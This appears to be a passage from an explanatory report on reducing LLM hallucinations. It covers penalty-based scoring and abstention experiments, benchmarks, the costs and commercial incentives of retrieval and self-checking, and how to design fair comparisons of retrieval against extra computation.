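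### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, which doesn't match its formula.)

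Say a model is 60% confident that the footbridge opened in 1893. At t = 0.75, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At t = 0.5, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, so it should answer.

School exams have used negative marking for decades. Kalai and colleagues further propose that the question tell the model the penalty and that established benchmarks such as SWE-bench adopt the rule. A hidden penalty favors a cautious model if it is high and a bold one if it is low. If the penalty is stated, one model can adjust and do best whatever the penalty is.

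Real users rarely state a threshold, as the *Nature* paper acknowledges. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions a penalty and still guess when it doesn't. Developers could instead change pre-training so that it penalizes "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction, but Vempala told IBM that this might have other undesirable consequences.

### Do models respond to the score?

Kalai and colleagues tested stated penalties on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, wording each penalty as an equivalent reward for abstaining. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. The table gives right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, which is the score at a penalty of 1:

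| Model | Penalty not mentioned | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Mentioning the penalty raised every model's score, but the models didn't respond to it strongly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by never answering.

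The experiment also shows why a company that advertises accuracy might reject a useful safeguard. On plain questions, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28 to 9 per 100, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 71% to 61%. Accuracy counts only correct answers, so it doesn't reflect the drop in wrong ones.

Vision-language models seem to respond less to penalties for wrong answers. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) tested their memory under two scoring rules. With 3 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 25%. With 1 point and −4, the threshold is 80%. None of the models abstained meaningfully more often under the harsher rule, and many abstained less.

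Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, combined a stated reward for abstaining with two other cues. Their prompt asks for a confidence score, announces 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and adds five principles such as "Always tell the truth". Under those payoffs, answering is worthwhile above 70% confidence. When a model abstained, the experimenters then made it give its best guess anyway, which shows whether it had withheld an error or a right answer. The table gives results on PopQA, the set about obscure subjects:

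| Model | Right, plain question | Wrong, plain question | Right, I-CALM | Wrong, I-CALM | Share of its right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45% | 52% | 36% | 20% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56% | 44% | 48% | 23% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 66% | 22% | 23% | 20% |

The prompt removed roughly half or more of the wrong answers without retraining. Just permitting "I don't know" as an answer worked less predictably. GPT-5 mini then answered 29% of the questions, and Llama answered almost none.

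Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM was 28.7% better at choosing which answers to withhold than the strongest alternative that answered equally often. That alternative collects the model's stated confidence and then applies a cut-off. The 28.7% is an average across three models, with I-CALM doing 78% better on Llama and 16% better on Gemini, but 8% worse on GPT-5 mini. For GPT-5 mini, a developer could leave out the payoffs and principles and just filter on stated confidence.

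Results with extreme payoffs suggest that the models don't calculate expected scores. When the penalty for an error rose from 1 to 100, a rational test-taker would have answered only when more than 99% sure, but GPT-5 mini withheld about the same share of its errors as before, 47% compared with 48%. When the reward for abstaining rose to 40, with only 1 point for a right answer, there was no reason to answer anything, but the model still gave 68% of its correct answers. The announced reward seems to work as a hint to be cautious.

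None of these experiments changes what a model is trained on. Stating a scoring rule in a prompt can show whether a model adapts to it, but Kalai and colleagues claim that years of accuracy scores shaped the models themselves. Training two copies of one model in the same way except for the scoring rule would test that claim much more directly.

### When better scoring isn't enough

A penalty helps only if a model can tell which answers to withhold. At t = 0.75, the model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time does best by answering nothing, which raises its score from −60 per 100 questions to zero. Its score improves even though it is no better at identifying which of its answers are wrong.

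Most models can partly separate their right answers from their wrong ones. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, withholding doubtful answers cut errors from 25 to 5 per 100 questions, but it also cut right answers from 75 to 36. If each error loses 1 point, answering everything scores 50 and withholding doubtful answers scores 31. If each error loses 3 points, the scores are 0 and 21. With a better confidence signal (an AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.71), the cautious policy would keep 54 right answers and score 39 at the 3-point penalty. Penalizing errors therefore gives developers a reason to improve the confidence signal, which scoring by accuracy alone does not, but they still have to find out how to improve it.

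OpenAI is more optimistic and argues that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answers. For example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori. This case is easy because the model lacks the whole subject. The footbridge is a harder case because the model has plenty of information about bridges, and its training data may include several dates for this one.

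### Benchmarks that subtract for errors

The most prominent test that penalizes wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a refusal counts as zero, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

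Only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the best score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, the best score is now 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

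Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part. From these figures we can work out roughly what each model did, and how it would score at other penalties:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
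|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025, first edition) | 54% | 41% | 5% | 54 | 13 | −67 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but when Carbon gives an answer, it is far more likely to be right. Which model ranks higher depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Google's progress since Gemini 3 Pro came much more from withholding wrong answers than from giving more correct ones, though the two editions aren't strictly comparable. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of 4%, but its net score is no higher than Fable's, so it must leave at least about half the questions without a full answer.

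Carbon's result suggests that the newest models separate right answers from wrong ones better than the older research implied. The simulated model also made 5 errors per 100 questions but got only 36 right, although it faced different questions. We can't tell from the published scores how many right answers Carbon withheld. Measuring that would require making Carbon guess after each refusal, as in the I-CALM experiment.

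Short questions may also make these models look more reliable than they are. HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, uses three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 54%. Longer reasoning led to longer answers with more claims, and each extra claim can be wrong. Neither model is current, but a single penalty per question works poorly for answers that contain many claims.

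Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam penalises a different weakness by measuring how often models get easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a top score of 92.4%.

### Have the main leaderboards changed?

Some benchmark indexes now base part of their score on avoiding hallucinations. Artificial Analysis combines its tests into an Intelligence Index that companies and journalists often quote. In version 4, accuracy and hallucination rate on its Omniscience test each counted for 6.25% of the total, according to VentureBeat. Version 5.0 gives 10% to accuracy and 5% to avoiding hallucinations, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

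The new weights favour knowledge over caution, but they still discourage wild guessing. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly earns about 10.4 of the 15 available points. If it guesses on another 10% and gets half of those right, its accuracy rises to 65%, but its hallucination rate rises from 12.5% to 29% and its score falls to 10.1. Under the old weights, the same guesses would have lost it more than twice as many points.

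Omniscience makes up only 15% of the index. HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, counts for another 10%, and a program grades it by matching answers to a key. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, a separate leaderboard for the text-only questions in the original, larger exam, ranks models by score alone, although it notes that leading models "systematically exhibit uncalibrated overconfidence in their answers".

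## What commercial reasons are there to leave these components out, or to add them?

Leaderboards influence developers, but so do the cost of each answer and the need to keep users. In September 2025, Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, responded to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to stop penalising models for abstaining. In an essay for The Conversation, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, he argued that users would leave a chatbot that often admitted ignorance, and that estimating uncertainty for every question would cost too much.

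### Would users leave a model that admits doubt?

Xing imagines ChatGPT answering "I don't know" to 30% of questions, which he calls a conservative estimate based on the analysis by Kalai and colleagues. But their paper doesn't estimate a rate for everyday questions. Its closest figure is an illustrative error rate of about 20% for questions about birthdays. People also use chatbots for tasks that rarely require abstaining, such as drafting emails and planning holidays.

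His evidence about users comes from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings than with displays that presented readings confidently, even when those readings later proved inaccurate. He gives no figures, and someone glancing at a pollution gauge may want something different from someone asking about a drug dose. The claim that users would abandon ChatGPT is therefore a conjecture, though a reasonable one to test.

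Companies do release models that abstain often on factual tests, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. ChatGPT has kept a large audience, which OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) puts at 1 billion people a week. However, those tests use difficult questions, so ordinary users will have seen the models abstain far less often than the results suggest. A proper test of Xing's claim would vary how often a chatbot abstains on everyday questions and count how many users return.

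Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the model's usual wording, people overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the experimenters reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

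Hedging can therefore help readers, at least when it follows a useful signal. The participants judged accuracy but didn't choose which chatbot to keep using, so a company can't tell from this experiment whether hedging would lose it customers.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes in which people chose between two answers from models with web search. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. This gives a company a good reason to add search and display links, but a much weaker one to check that the links support the answer. A strict check could make an answer less popular by removing citations.

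### What a check adds to the price

Xing's cost argument is that a model has to consider several possible answers and estimate its confidence in them, which becomes expensive for a service with millions of questions a day. He gives no prices, but developers' price lists allow a rough calculation. OpenAI calculates the basic charge for a request as

charge = (input tokens × input rate + output tokens × output rate) / 1,000,000

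with a lower rate for input that its servers have already stored. For chat-latest, a ChatGPT model that it sells to outside developers, OpenAI charges $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Suppose a question takes 200 tokens and its answer 300. The question costs 0.1 cents and the answer 0.9 cents, so the total is 1 cent.

A web search adds 1 cent for the call, plus the model's input rate for the text it returns. The amount of text varies, but OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a fixed charge of 8,000 tokens per search for two older small models, which is a reasonable guess for this example. At $5 per million tokens, that text costs 4 cents, four times as much as the call.

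Searching a company's own files is much cheaper. The call costs 0.25 cents, and five 100-word passages, or about 670 tokens, cost another 0.3 cents. The table compares these options with two ways of sampling ten extra answers to see whether the model is consistent:

| What the system does | Extra work assumed | Extra charge | Total per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | None | None | 1.0¢ |
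| Also states its confidence | 10 output tokens | 0.03¢ | 1.03¢ |
| Searches the company's files | One call and 670 tokens of text | 0.6¢ | 1.6¢ |
| Samples ten one-line answers | 200 input and 20 output tokens each | 1.6¢ | 2.6¢ |
| Searches the web once | One call and 8,000 tokens of text | 5.0¢ | 6.0¢ |
| Samples ten full answers | 200 input and 300 output tokens each | 10.0¢ | 11.0¢ |

The sampling figures don't include the cost of comparing the answers. Having the same model sort ten full answers by meaning in one request would add about 2 cents.

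Sampling can be expensive, as Xing says, because ten extra full answers multiply the price by 11. Having the model state its confidence costs almost nothing, and a developer that can read its model's activations can run a probe for very little. Sampling is also cheap if the fact in doubt fits on one line. Ten short samples to check the date of the Tarnbury footbridge would cost about a third as much as one web search.

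Google charges $14 per 1,000 searches after 5,000 free ones a month. It charges for every query the model makes, so a question that leads to three searches costs an extra 4.2 cents. The service cost $35 per 1,000 queries when it launched, according to The Decoder's *Google adds search to Gemini API with premium pricing*. The price per search has since fallen by 60%, but three searches now cost more than one did at launch.

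These are prices for outside developers, and a company's own costs are presumably lower. The total can still be large for a free service. If each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users asked one question that required an extra web search, the searches would cost $50 million a week at list prices.

Whether a search is worth paying for depends on what an error costs and who bears that cost. If a 5-cent search cuts the chance of a wrong answer by ten percentage points, it pays for itself whenever an error costs more than 50 cents. A law firm would readily pay for the search. A company answering a free user's quiz question may earn very little whether the answer is right or wrong.

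### Delay and the router

OpenAI has removed one slow, expensive component from free accounts. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that sent some questions to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said soon afterwards that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

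Four months later, OpenAI reversed this for users of its free and low-cost Go plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced on 11 December 2025 that these users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select reasoning manually. The stated purpose was "to maximize choice". OpenAI also told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved.

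Another reason, which The Decoder attributes to one unnamed source, is that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning can take minutes. The article doesn't give the size of the drop or describe a comparison that would isolate its cause. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* notes that users were already angry about the router and about GPT-5's colder personality, so some could have left for those reasons instead of the delay.

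Cost probably played a part. The rise from under 1% to 7% meant that free users were using reasoning models at least seven times as much. Plus and Pro subscribers, who also have to wait for reasoning, kept the router. Their subscriptions helped pay for the computation, though they may also have had harder questions and minded the delay less.

The reversal is only indirect evidence about grounding, because a reasoning model may run for several minutes without using any source outside its weights, and OpenAI didn't remove web search from free accounts at the same time. But the case shows that a company may withdraw a component that improves answers if most users don't pay for it. OpenAI also had to consider safety, because the router had been sending messages from users in apparent distress to models designed for such conversations. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on safety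 tests.

The free service has changed several times since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes the default for all logged-in users as part of "a single auto-switching system", which suggests some automatic switching returned. In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the free default and added a Think button for harder questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* notes that the button gives Luna more time to reason but doesn't switch to another model, and that smaller models like Luna generally make more errors. The article also says users had largely ignored the earlier model switcher. A check that users have to select may therefore reach few of the people who need it.

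Developers have also tried to make waiting less noticeable. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while still reasoning or using tools, then add what it finds. ChatGPT's voice mode uses short phrases to let people know it is searching. Starting early makes a slow check easier to tolerate, but readers may see a claim before the check has finished. If the answer begins by giving 1887 as the year a footbridge opened and a search then finds 1893, people who have already stopped reading will miss the correction.

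### Copyright, liability and withheld probabilities

A system that retrieves a publisher's article copies the text, and its summary may replace a visit to the publisher's site. When Google launched its search service for developers, The Decoder described such paraphrasing as "uncharted legal territory". Publishers have brought several cases over it. Dow Jones and the New York Post sued Perplexity in October 2024 for using their articles to answer questions. In November 2025, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss publishers' claims that Cohere's summaries copied too much of their articles. Neither the lawsuit nor the ruling settled whether this use of retrieved text counts as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

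The copyright risk gives companies a reason to license their sources or keep summaries short. It gives them less reason to rely instead on what a model learned in training, because training creates copyright risks too. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

A company might also worry that its own monitoring could be used against it in court. Suppose a chatbot confidently recommends a drug dose while an internal log records only 30% confidence. A patient's lawyer could argue that the company had a warning and ignored it. No court or legal scholar appears to have concluded that self-monitoring increases a developer's liability in this way.

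*Walters v. OpenAI* gives some support to the opposite view. A radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and had tried to reduce errors. This was a single trial court applying defamation law, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a court would decide a medical case. But it suggests that trying to prevent false statements and warning users about them can help developers in court.

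Security is a clearer reason for withholding token probabilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes recovering the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using information available through the company's developer service. OpenAI and Google then introduced defences. Detailed probabilities can also help a competitor train a model to imitate the original.

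In 2025, Anthropic's developer service didn't return token probabilities, and neither did OpenAI's for its early reasoning models. The companies can still use the probabilities in their own products, but customers lose one of the confidence signals that take the least computation and are left with the model's stated confidence or repeated sampling. It is also harder for outsiders to check a company's claims about how well its models assess themselves.

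### Why companies add them

Retrieval lets companies sell services that a model can't provide from memory. For example, a model can't learn someone's current bank balance from pre-training on public text. In January 2026, OpenAI began offering a health service that connects to users' medical records and wellness apps, so that answers can be "grounded" in their own data. A similar service for personal finances reached free users in the United States in October. ChatGPT can also search a subscriber's past conversations and link to the one it used. People use these products for the retrieval, so leaving it out to save money would make little sense. OpenAI's use of "grounded" means that the model receives the data, but it doesn't guarantee that every answer follows from it.

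Google also offers a separate check of finished answers, which it describes in *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*. A signed-in user opens a menu below an answer and asks for it to be double-checked. Google Search then looks for related web pages, and the app highlights statements in two colours:

- Green means that the search found content that is probably similar to the statement.
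- Orange means that it found content that is probably different, or found nothing relevant.

Statements without a highlight either don't make a factual claim or can't be assessed with the information available. The feature also skips some content, such as computer code.

An orange highlight is hard to interpret because a contradicted statement looks the same as one that nobody has written about. A green highlight can also mislead, since 1887 could turn green if most websites repeat that wrong date for the footbridge. Google warns that Gemini didn't necessarily use the linked page to write the answer, so the feature can support a statement but can't show where it came from. Google avoids running the check on every answer by having users request it, but a user who trusts a wrong answer has little reason to open the menu.

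Companies also compete publicly on factual accuracy. CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5, at its launch in August 2025, was about 45% less likely than GPT-4o to give a response with a factual error when using web search, and made about 80% fewer factual errors than OpenAI's o3 when using extended reasoning. A year later, OpenAI reported that on finance, medicine and law prompts, responses with at least one factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol. The company said Sol was more reliable because it used sources better.

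This was an internal test, and OpenAI's announcement didn't give the starting rate, so a 68% reduction could mean a drop from 30% of responses to about 10%, or from 3% to about 1%. The company had also made Sol's answers more focused, and shorter answers have fewer opportunities for error. If every claim has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, cutting an answer from ten claims to five lowers its chance of containing an error from 26% to 14%, without making any individual claim more reliable. Even so, a company wouldn't advertise these figures unless it expected accuracy to attract users.

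Products for businesses suggest that some customers will pay for grounding and checking. Amazon sells automated checks of chatbot statements against company policies, and Cohere trained Command R+ to cite documents. OpenAI charges for web and file search, which also suggests a market, but its prices don't show how many customers use these tools or insist on sources before they buy. Xing limits his argument to consumer products because he accepts that in medicine, finance and supply chains, errors can cost much more than the computation needed to estimate uncertainty.

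### When would a company pay for checking?

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, turn this difference between customers into an economic model. Competing firms buy answers from a model provider, check them and resell them. A firm that puts effort e into checking reduces the chance of a hallucination from h₀ to

h = h₀ exp(−βe)

where β measures how effective the checking is. Customers can't see the effort, but they notice every hallucination and leave for good when one occurs. Checking is therefore worthwhile for the firm only if

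c(e) ≤ δ(h₀ − h)V

Here c(e) is the cost of checking, V is the value of keeping the customer, and δ is the weight the firm gives to the next period compared with this one. If δ is zero, the firm does no checking, because checking costs money now and the firm gives no weight to future business.

In their numerical example, a low-stakes user gains 1 from a right answer and loses 1.5 from a hallucination. A high-stakes user gains 3 and loses 10. The cheaper of two models costs the firm 0.05 per answer and hallucinates 20% of the time. With β at 0.7 and δ at 0.95, checking effort levels off at about 1.97. This effort costs 0.49 per answer and, by their formula, reduces hallucinations to 5%. (The paper reports a rate below 2%, which doesn't match these settings.)

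The firm could still keep the 0.49 and skip the check. To prevent this, the price has to include a profit of about 0.33, which gives the firm a reason to keep the customer. The full price is then 0.05 + 0.49 + 0.33 = 0.87, and low-stakes users gain almost nothing from the service. More checking would drive them away, so effort stops rising.

Iyidogan and Ozkes predict that firms will check more as the share of high-stakes users grows, so legal and medical services should be more reliable and more expensive. In their example, when that share passes 26%, firms also switch to a costlier model that hallucinates less before any checking.

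The weakest assumption is that customers notice every hallucination. Someone who reads that the footbridge opened in 1887 may believe it for years. If customers noticed only half of the hallucinations, then by the same equations a developer would need a profit of about 0.50 to sustain the same effort, and the price would rise to 1.04, which is more than a right answer is worth to a low-stakes user. Competition may therefore produce much less checking when errors are hard to spot, even if they do as much harm.

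*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) examines whether people can pick out a grounded system by comparing two answers. One system has the true answer, and the other has no information but can invent something plausible. Each answers in whatever way is most likely to get it selected. The judge wants to select the grounded system but has only rough knowledge of the subject.

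The true answer is a number spread evenly between −1 and 1. The judge has her own estimate, which is wrong by at most ε̄, and rejects any answer further than ε̄ from that estimate. If both answers pass and she chooses at random, the ungrounded system does best by avoiding extreme answers, because moderate ones are more likely to seem plausible. In the judge's best equilibrium, she leans towards the more extreme answer when both pass. This removes the advantage of playing safe, and the grounded system does best by telling the truth. She then selects it with probability

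1 − ε̄/2 + ε̄²/6

She picks the grounded system 95% of the time if her estimate is never off by more than 0.1, but 67% of the time if it can be off by 1. Grounding therefore brings the smallest competitive advantage with users who know least about the subject, although those users may need grounding most.

The result assumes that judges care about finding the grounded system and break ties in a way that keeps both systems honest. The votes in *Search Arena* suggest that real users can be swayed by citations that don't support an answer, and an ungrounded system could learn to supply them. The model also doesn't let either system answer "I don't know". It treats grounding as free, so it can help explain why users might reward grounding, but not whether the reward would cover a 5-cent search.

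Hörner and Onuchic also predict that a system with a good reputation will give safer, more expected answers than a less trusted system when both lack the relevant information. Researchers could test this by showing users the same systems under different names and training each system on the users' choices.

Even when reliability is profitable, the company best placed to improve it may not receive the profit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give wrong advice about cancellations. The agencies bear the cost of those errors, and both they and the provider can pay for more safety training.

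Competition makes the agencies invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each one wins customers from the others. Tsoy's formulas can give a safety level about 53% above the one that maximises joint profit when five agencies sell moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and error costs fall in inverse proportion to the amount of training data. But fiercer competition leaves the agencies with less profit to protect, so it can reduce total investment in some markets.

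The provider may invest too little because its improvements benefit every agency, but it receives only part of the gain through fees. Suppose it charges subscriptions, receives half of the gain, and has training data that carries over only partly to the agencies' work (a transfer value of 0.5). It would then invest about a quarter of the amount that maximises joint profit while the agencies are also investing. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard could raise investment, though a very strict one might make the agencies stop using the model or drive the provider out of the market.

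These predictions apply only loosely to retrieval and self-checking. Tsoy models spending on training, whereas a search adds a cost to every answer. The main version also assumes that the model's mistakes don't damage the provider's own reputation. OpenAI and Google sell models to other businesses but also run chatbots under their own names, so unlike the travel agencies' supplier, they have a direct reason to reduce errors.

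## What would a fair comparison with pattern-based generation require, and what have the closest ones found?

A fair test would take one model and add one component at a time. A company deciding whether a 5-cent search is worth the money could then see how many wrong answers the search itself prevents. Product comparisons rarely show this, because a new chatbot may have a better model, better search and shorter answers than the old one. Research comparisons can have the same problem. Haque and colleagues, for example, gave their self-checking pipeline a search engine but gave its baseline none.

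### One model, four arms

The arms of an experiment are the versions it compares. Four arms would separate the main explanations for a better score:

| Arm | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Plain | Answers once, from memory |
| Extra compute | Answers from memory many times and gives the most common answer, or reasons for longer |
| Retrieval | Fetches documents and answers with them in the prompt |
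| Retrieval with self-assessment | Also estimates its confidence, and uses the estimate to search again, add a hedge or decline |

The gap between the plain and extra-compute arms shows what more computation achieves without new information, and the gap between the extra-compute and retrieval arms shows what the documents add. Huang and colleagues' experiments show why the extra-compute arm matters. A simple majority vote beat a debate between models when both used the same number of responses.

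Self-assessment costs something too, so the retrieval arm needs the same budget, perhaps spent on several answers from the same documents. With that done, any remaining gap between the last two arms comes from the self-assessment. (A fifth arm, with self-assessment but no documents, would show whether the two components help each other.)

Suppose experimenters ask all four arms 100 questions about bridges like the one in Tarnbury. These results are invented:

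| Arm | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Extra compute | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Retrieval with self-assessment | 66 | 14 | 20 |

Of the 36 errors removed between the top and bottom rows, computation accounts for 4, documents for 16 and self-assessment for 16. A developer who ran only those two rows could credit the whole 72% reduction to self-monitoring. Even the 16 overstates the effect of self-assessment, because any system makes fewer errors if it answers fewer questions. Withholding 20 of the retrieval arm's answers at random would leave 56 right and 24 wrong. Using the confidence signal to choose which answers to withhold leaves 10 more right and 10 fewer wrong. A stricter control would withhold answers to questions with rare names, to rule out a learned habit of hedging on them.

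### What the arms must have in common

Researchers need to report both one-time costs, such as training the model and indexing the documents, and the costs of each question, such as searching, reading the passages and drawing extra samples. Retrieval can look cheap if they count only the training it saves, and expensive if they count only the price per answer.

The comparison is also unfair if the datastore contains text that the model never saw in training, because the retrieval arm then has more information as well as a different way of using it. Researchers can separate these effects by building one datastore from the model's own training text and another from new text.

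The datastore may also contain the test questions and their answers, because many benchmarks are on the web. A search can then return the correct answer. A model without retrieval may have memorised the same page, but a retrieved copy is much easier to use. Experimenters should remove documents that overlap with the questions and report how much the scores change.

Arms that decline at different rates also need a comparison across the whole utility–error curve, not at a single cut-off.

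Finally, small differences take many questions to detect. Suppose exactly one of the two arms is right on 20% of the questions. Detecting a real gap of two percentage points four times out of five would then take about 3,900 questions (0.20 × (2.8 / 0.02)²).

### Searching the training data again

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the first three arms in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*. They trained five models on open collections of web pages, research papers, mathematics and Wikipedia, then used the same collections, about 1.2 trillion tokens, as the datastore. For each question, an embedding model found candidate passages, and a small model called a reranker scored the best 100 against the question and sorted them.

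They expressed the benefit as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more training a plain model would need to match the model with retrieval. To estimate it, they fitted a curve to the plain models' accuracy on MMLU, the broad knowledge exam:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + exp(−0.7968 × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀(2.48 × 10²²))))

C is the training compute, and 0.25 is the score from guessing among four options. The smallest model used 5.64 × 10²¹ training operations and scored 60.6% with retrieval. On the curve, a model without retrieval would need 2.98 × 10²² operations to reach that score, so the multiplier is 5.3.

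| Model size (parameters) | Plain | With retrieval | Reported multiplier | Multiplier with both scores read from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 | 4.0 |

The reported average is 4.9, and Fang and colleagues conclude that retrieval becomes less effective as models grow. The drop to 2.9 at the largest size is less certain than it looks, because their method divides a compute figure from the curve by the compute the model actually used, and the curve doesn't fit every model. It predicts 77.7% for the largest plain model, which scored 76.3%. The last column removes this mismatch by using the curve for both scores. The average then barely changes, at 5.0, but the multiplier levels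 off at about 4. Both versions also rely on extrapolation, because the curve has to cover nearly three times more compute than any of the models used.

The multiplier counts only pre-training compute, so it omits the compute needed to embed the documents, search them, rerank the results and read longer prompts. Embedding adds little for large models. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, running 1.2 trillion tokens through the 600-million-parameter embedding model takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. That is a quarter of the compute used to train the smallest model, but only 0.2% of the compute for the largest. Searching, reranking and reading longer prompts could matter much more, because they recur with every question.

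Contamination explains little of the MMLU result. Fang and colleagues found that their datasets contained 14.1% of the MMLU questions and 32.0% of those in Math-500, a set of math problems. When they removed documents that shared a long enough run of tokens with a test question, retrieval helped almost as much as before on MMLU and somewhat less on Math-500. This filter would miss paraphrased questions.

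### Sampling against retrieval on one model

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the reader fixed as Llama 3.1 8B and compared retrieval with repeated sampling and a majority vote. The figures are percentages of right answers:

| Method | MMLU | Math-500 | GPQA (hard science) | SimpleQA (short facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.6 | 48.7 | 30.6 | 1.5 |
| Repeated sampling | 75.3 | 55.9 | 31.4 | not applicable |
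| Retrieval | 76.6 | 56.7 | 33.2 | 65.7 |
| Retrieval with reranking | 77.7 | 56.8 | 34.8 | 74.0 |
| Retrieval with reranking and sampling | 81.0 | 64.3 | 36.1 | not applicable |

Retrieval raised Llama's MMLU score by five points, but sampling alone raised it by 3.7, so comparing retrieval only with plain Llama would overstate what the documents contributed. Retrieval's advantage over extra computation was 1.3 points, or 2.4 with reranking. On Math-500, the advantage was less than one point. On SimpleQA, retrieval raised accuracy from almost nothing to 74%, which voting could not do because it can't produce facts that the model doesn't have.

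Combining the two methods added 9.4 points on MMLU, nearly the sum of the 3.7 from sampling alone and the 6.1 from reranked retrieval alone, so they evidently fix mostly different errors.

This comparison still doesn't hold computation equal. Fang and colleagues don't state how many samples the vote used or how much computation a retrieved answer takes. If each passage has 500 tokens, the reranker processes 100 passages, and Llama processes the best ten, a retrieved answer takes roughly as much computation as a dozen plain answers of 700 tokens each, including the question. If the vote used fewer than a dozen samples, the retrieval arm would have used more computation.

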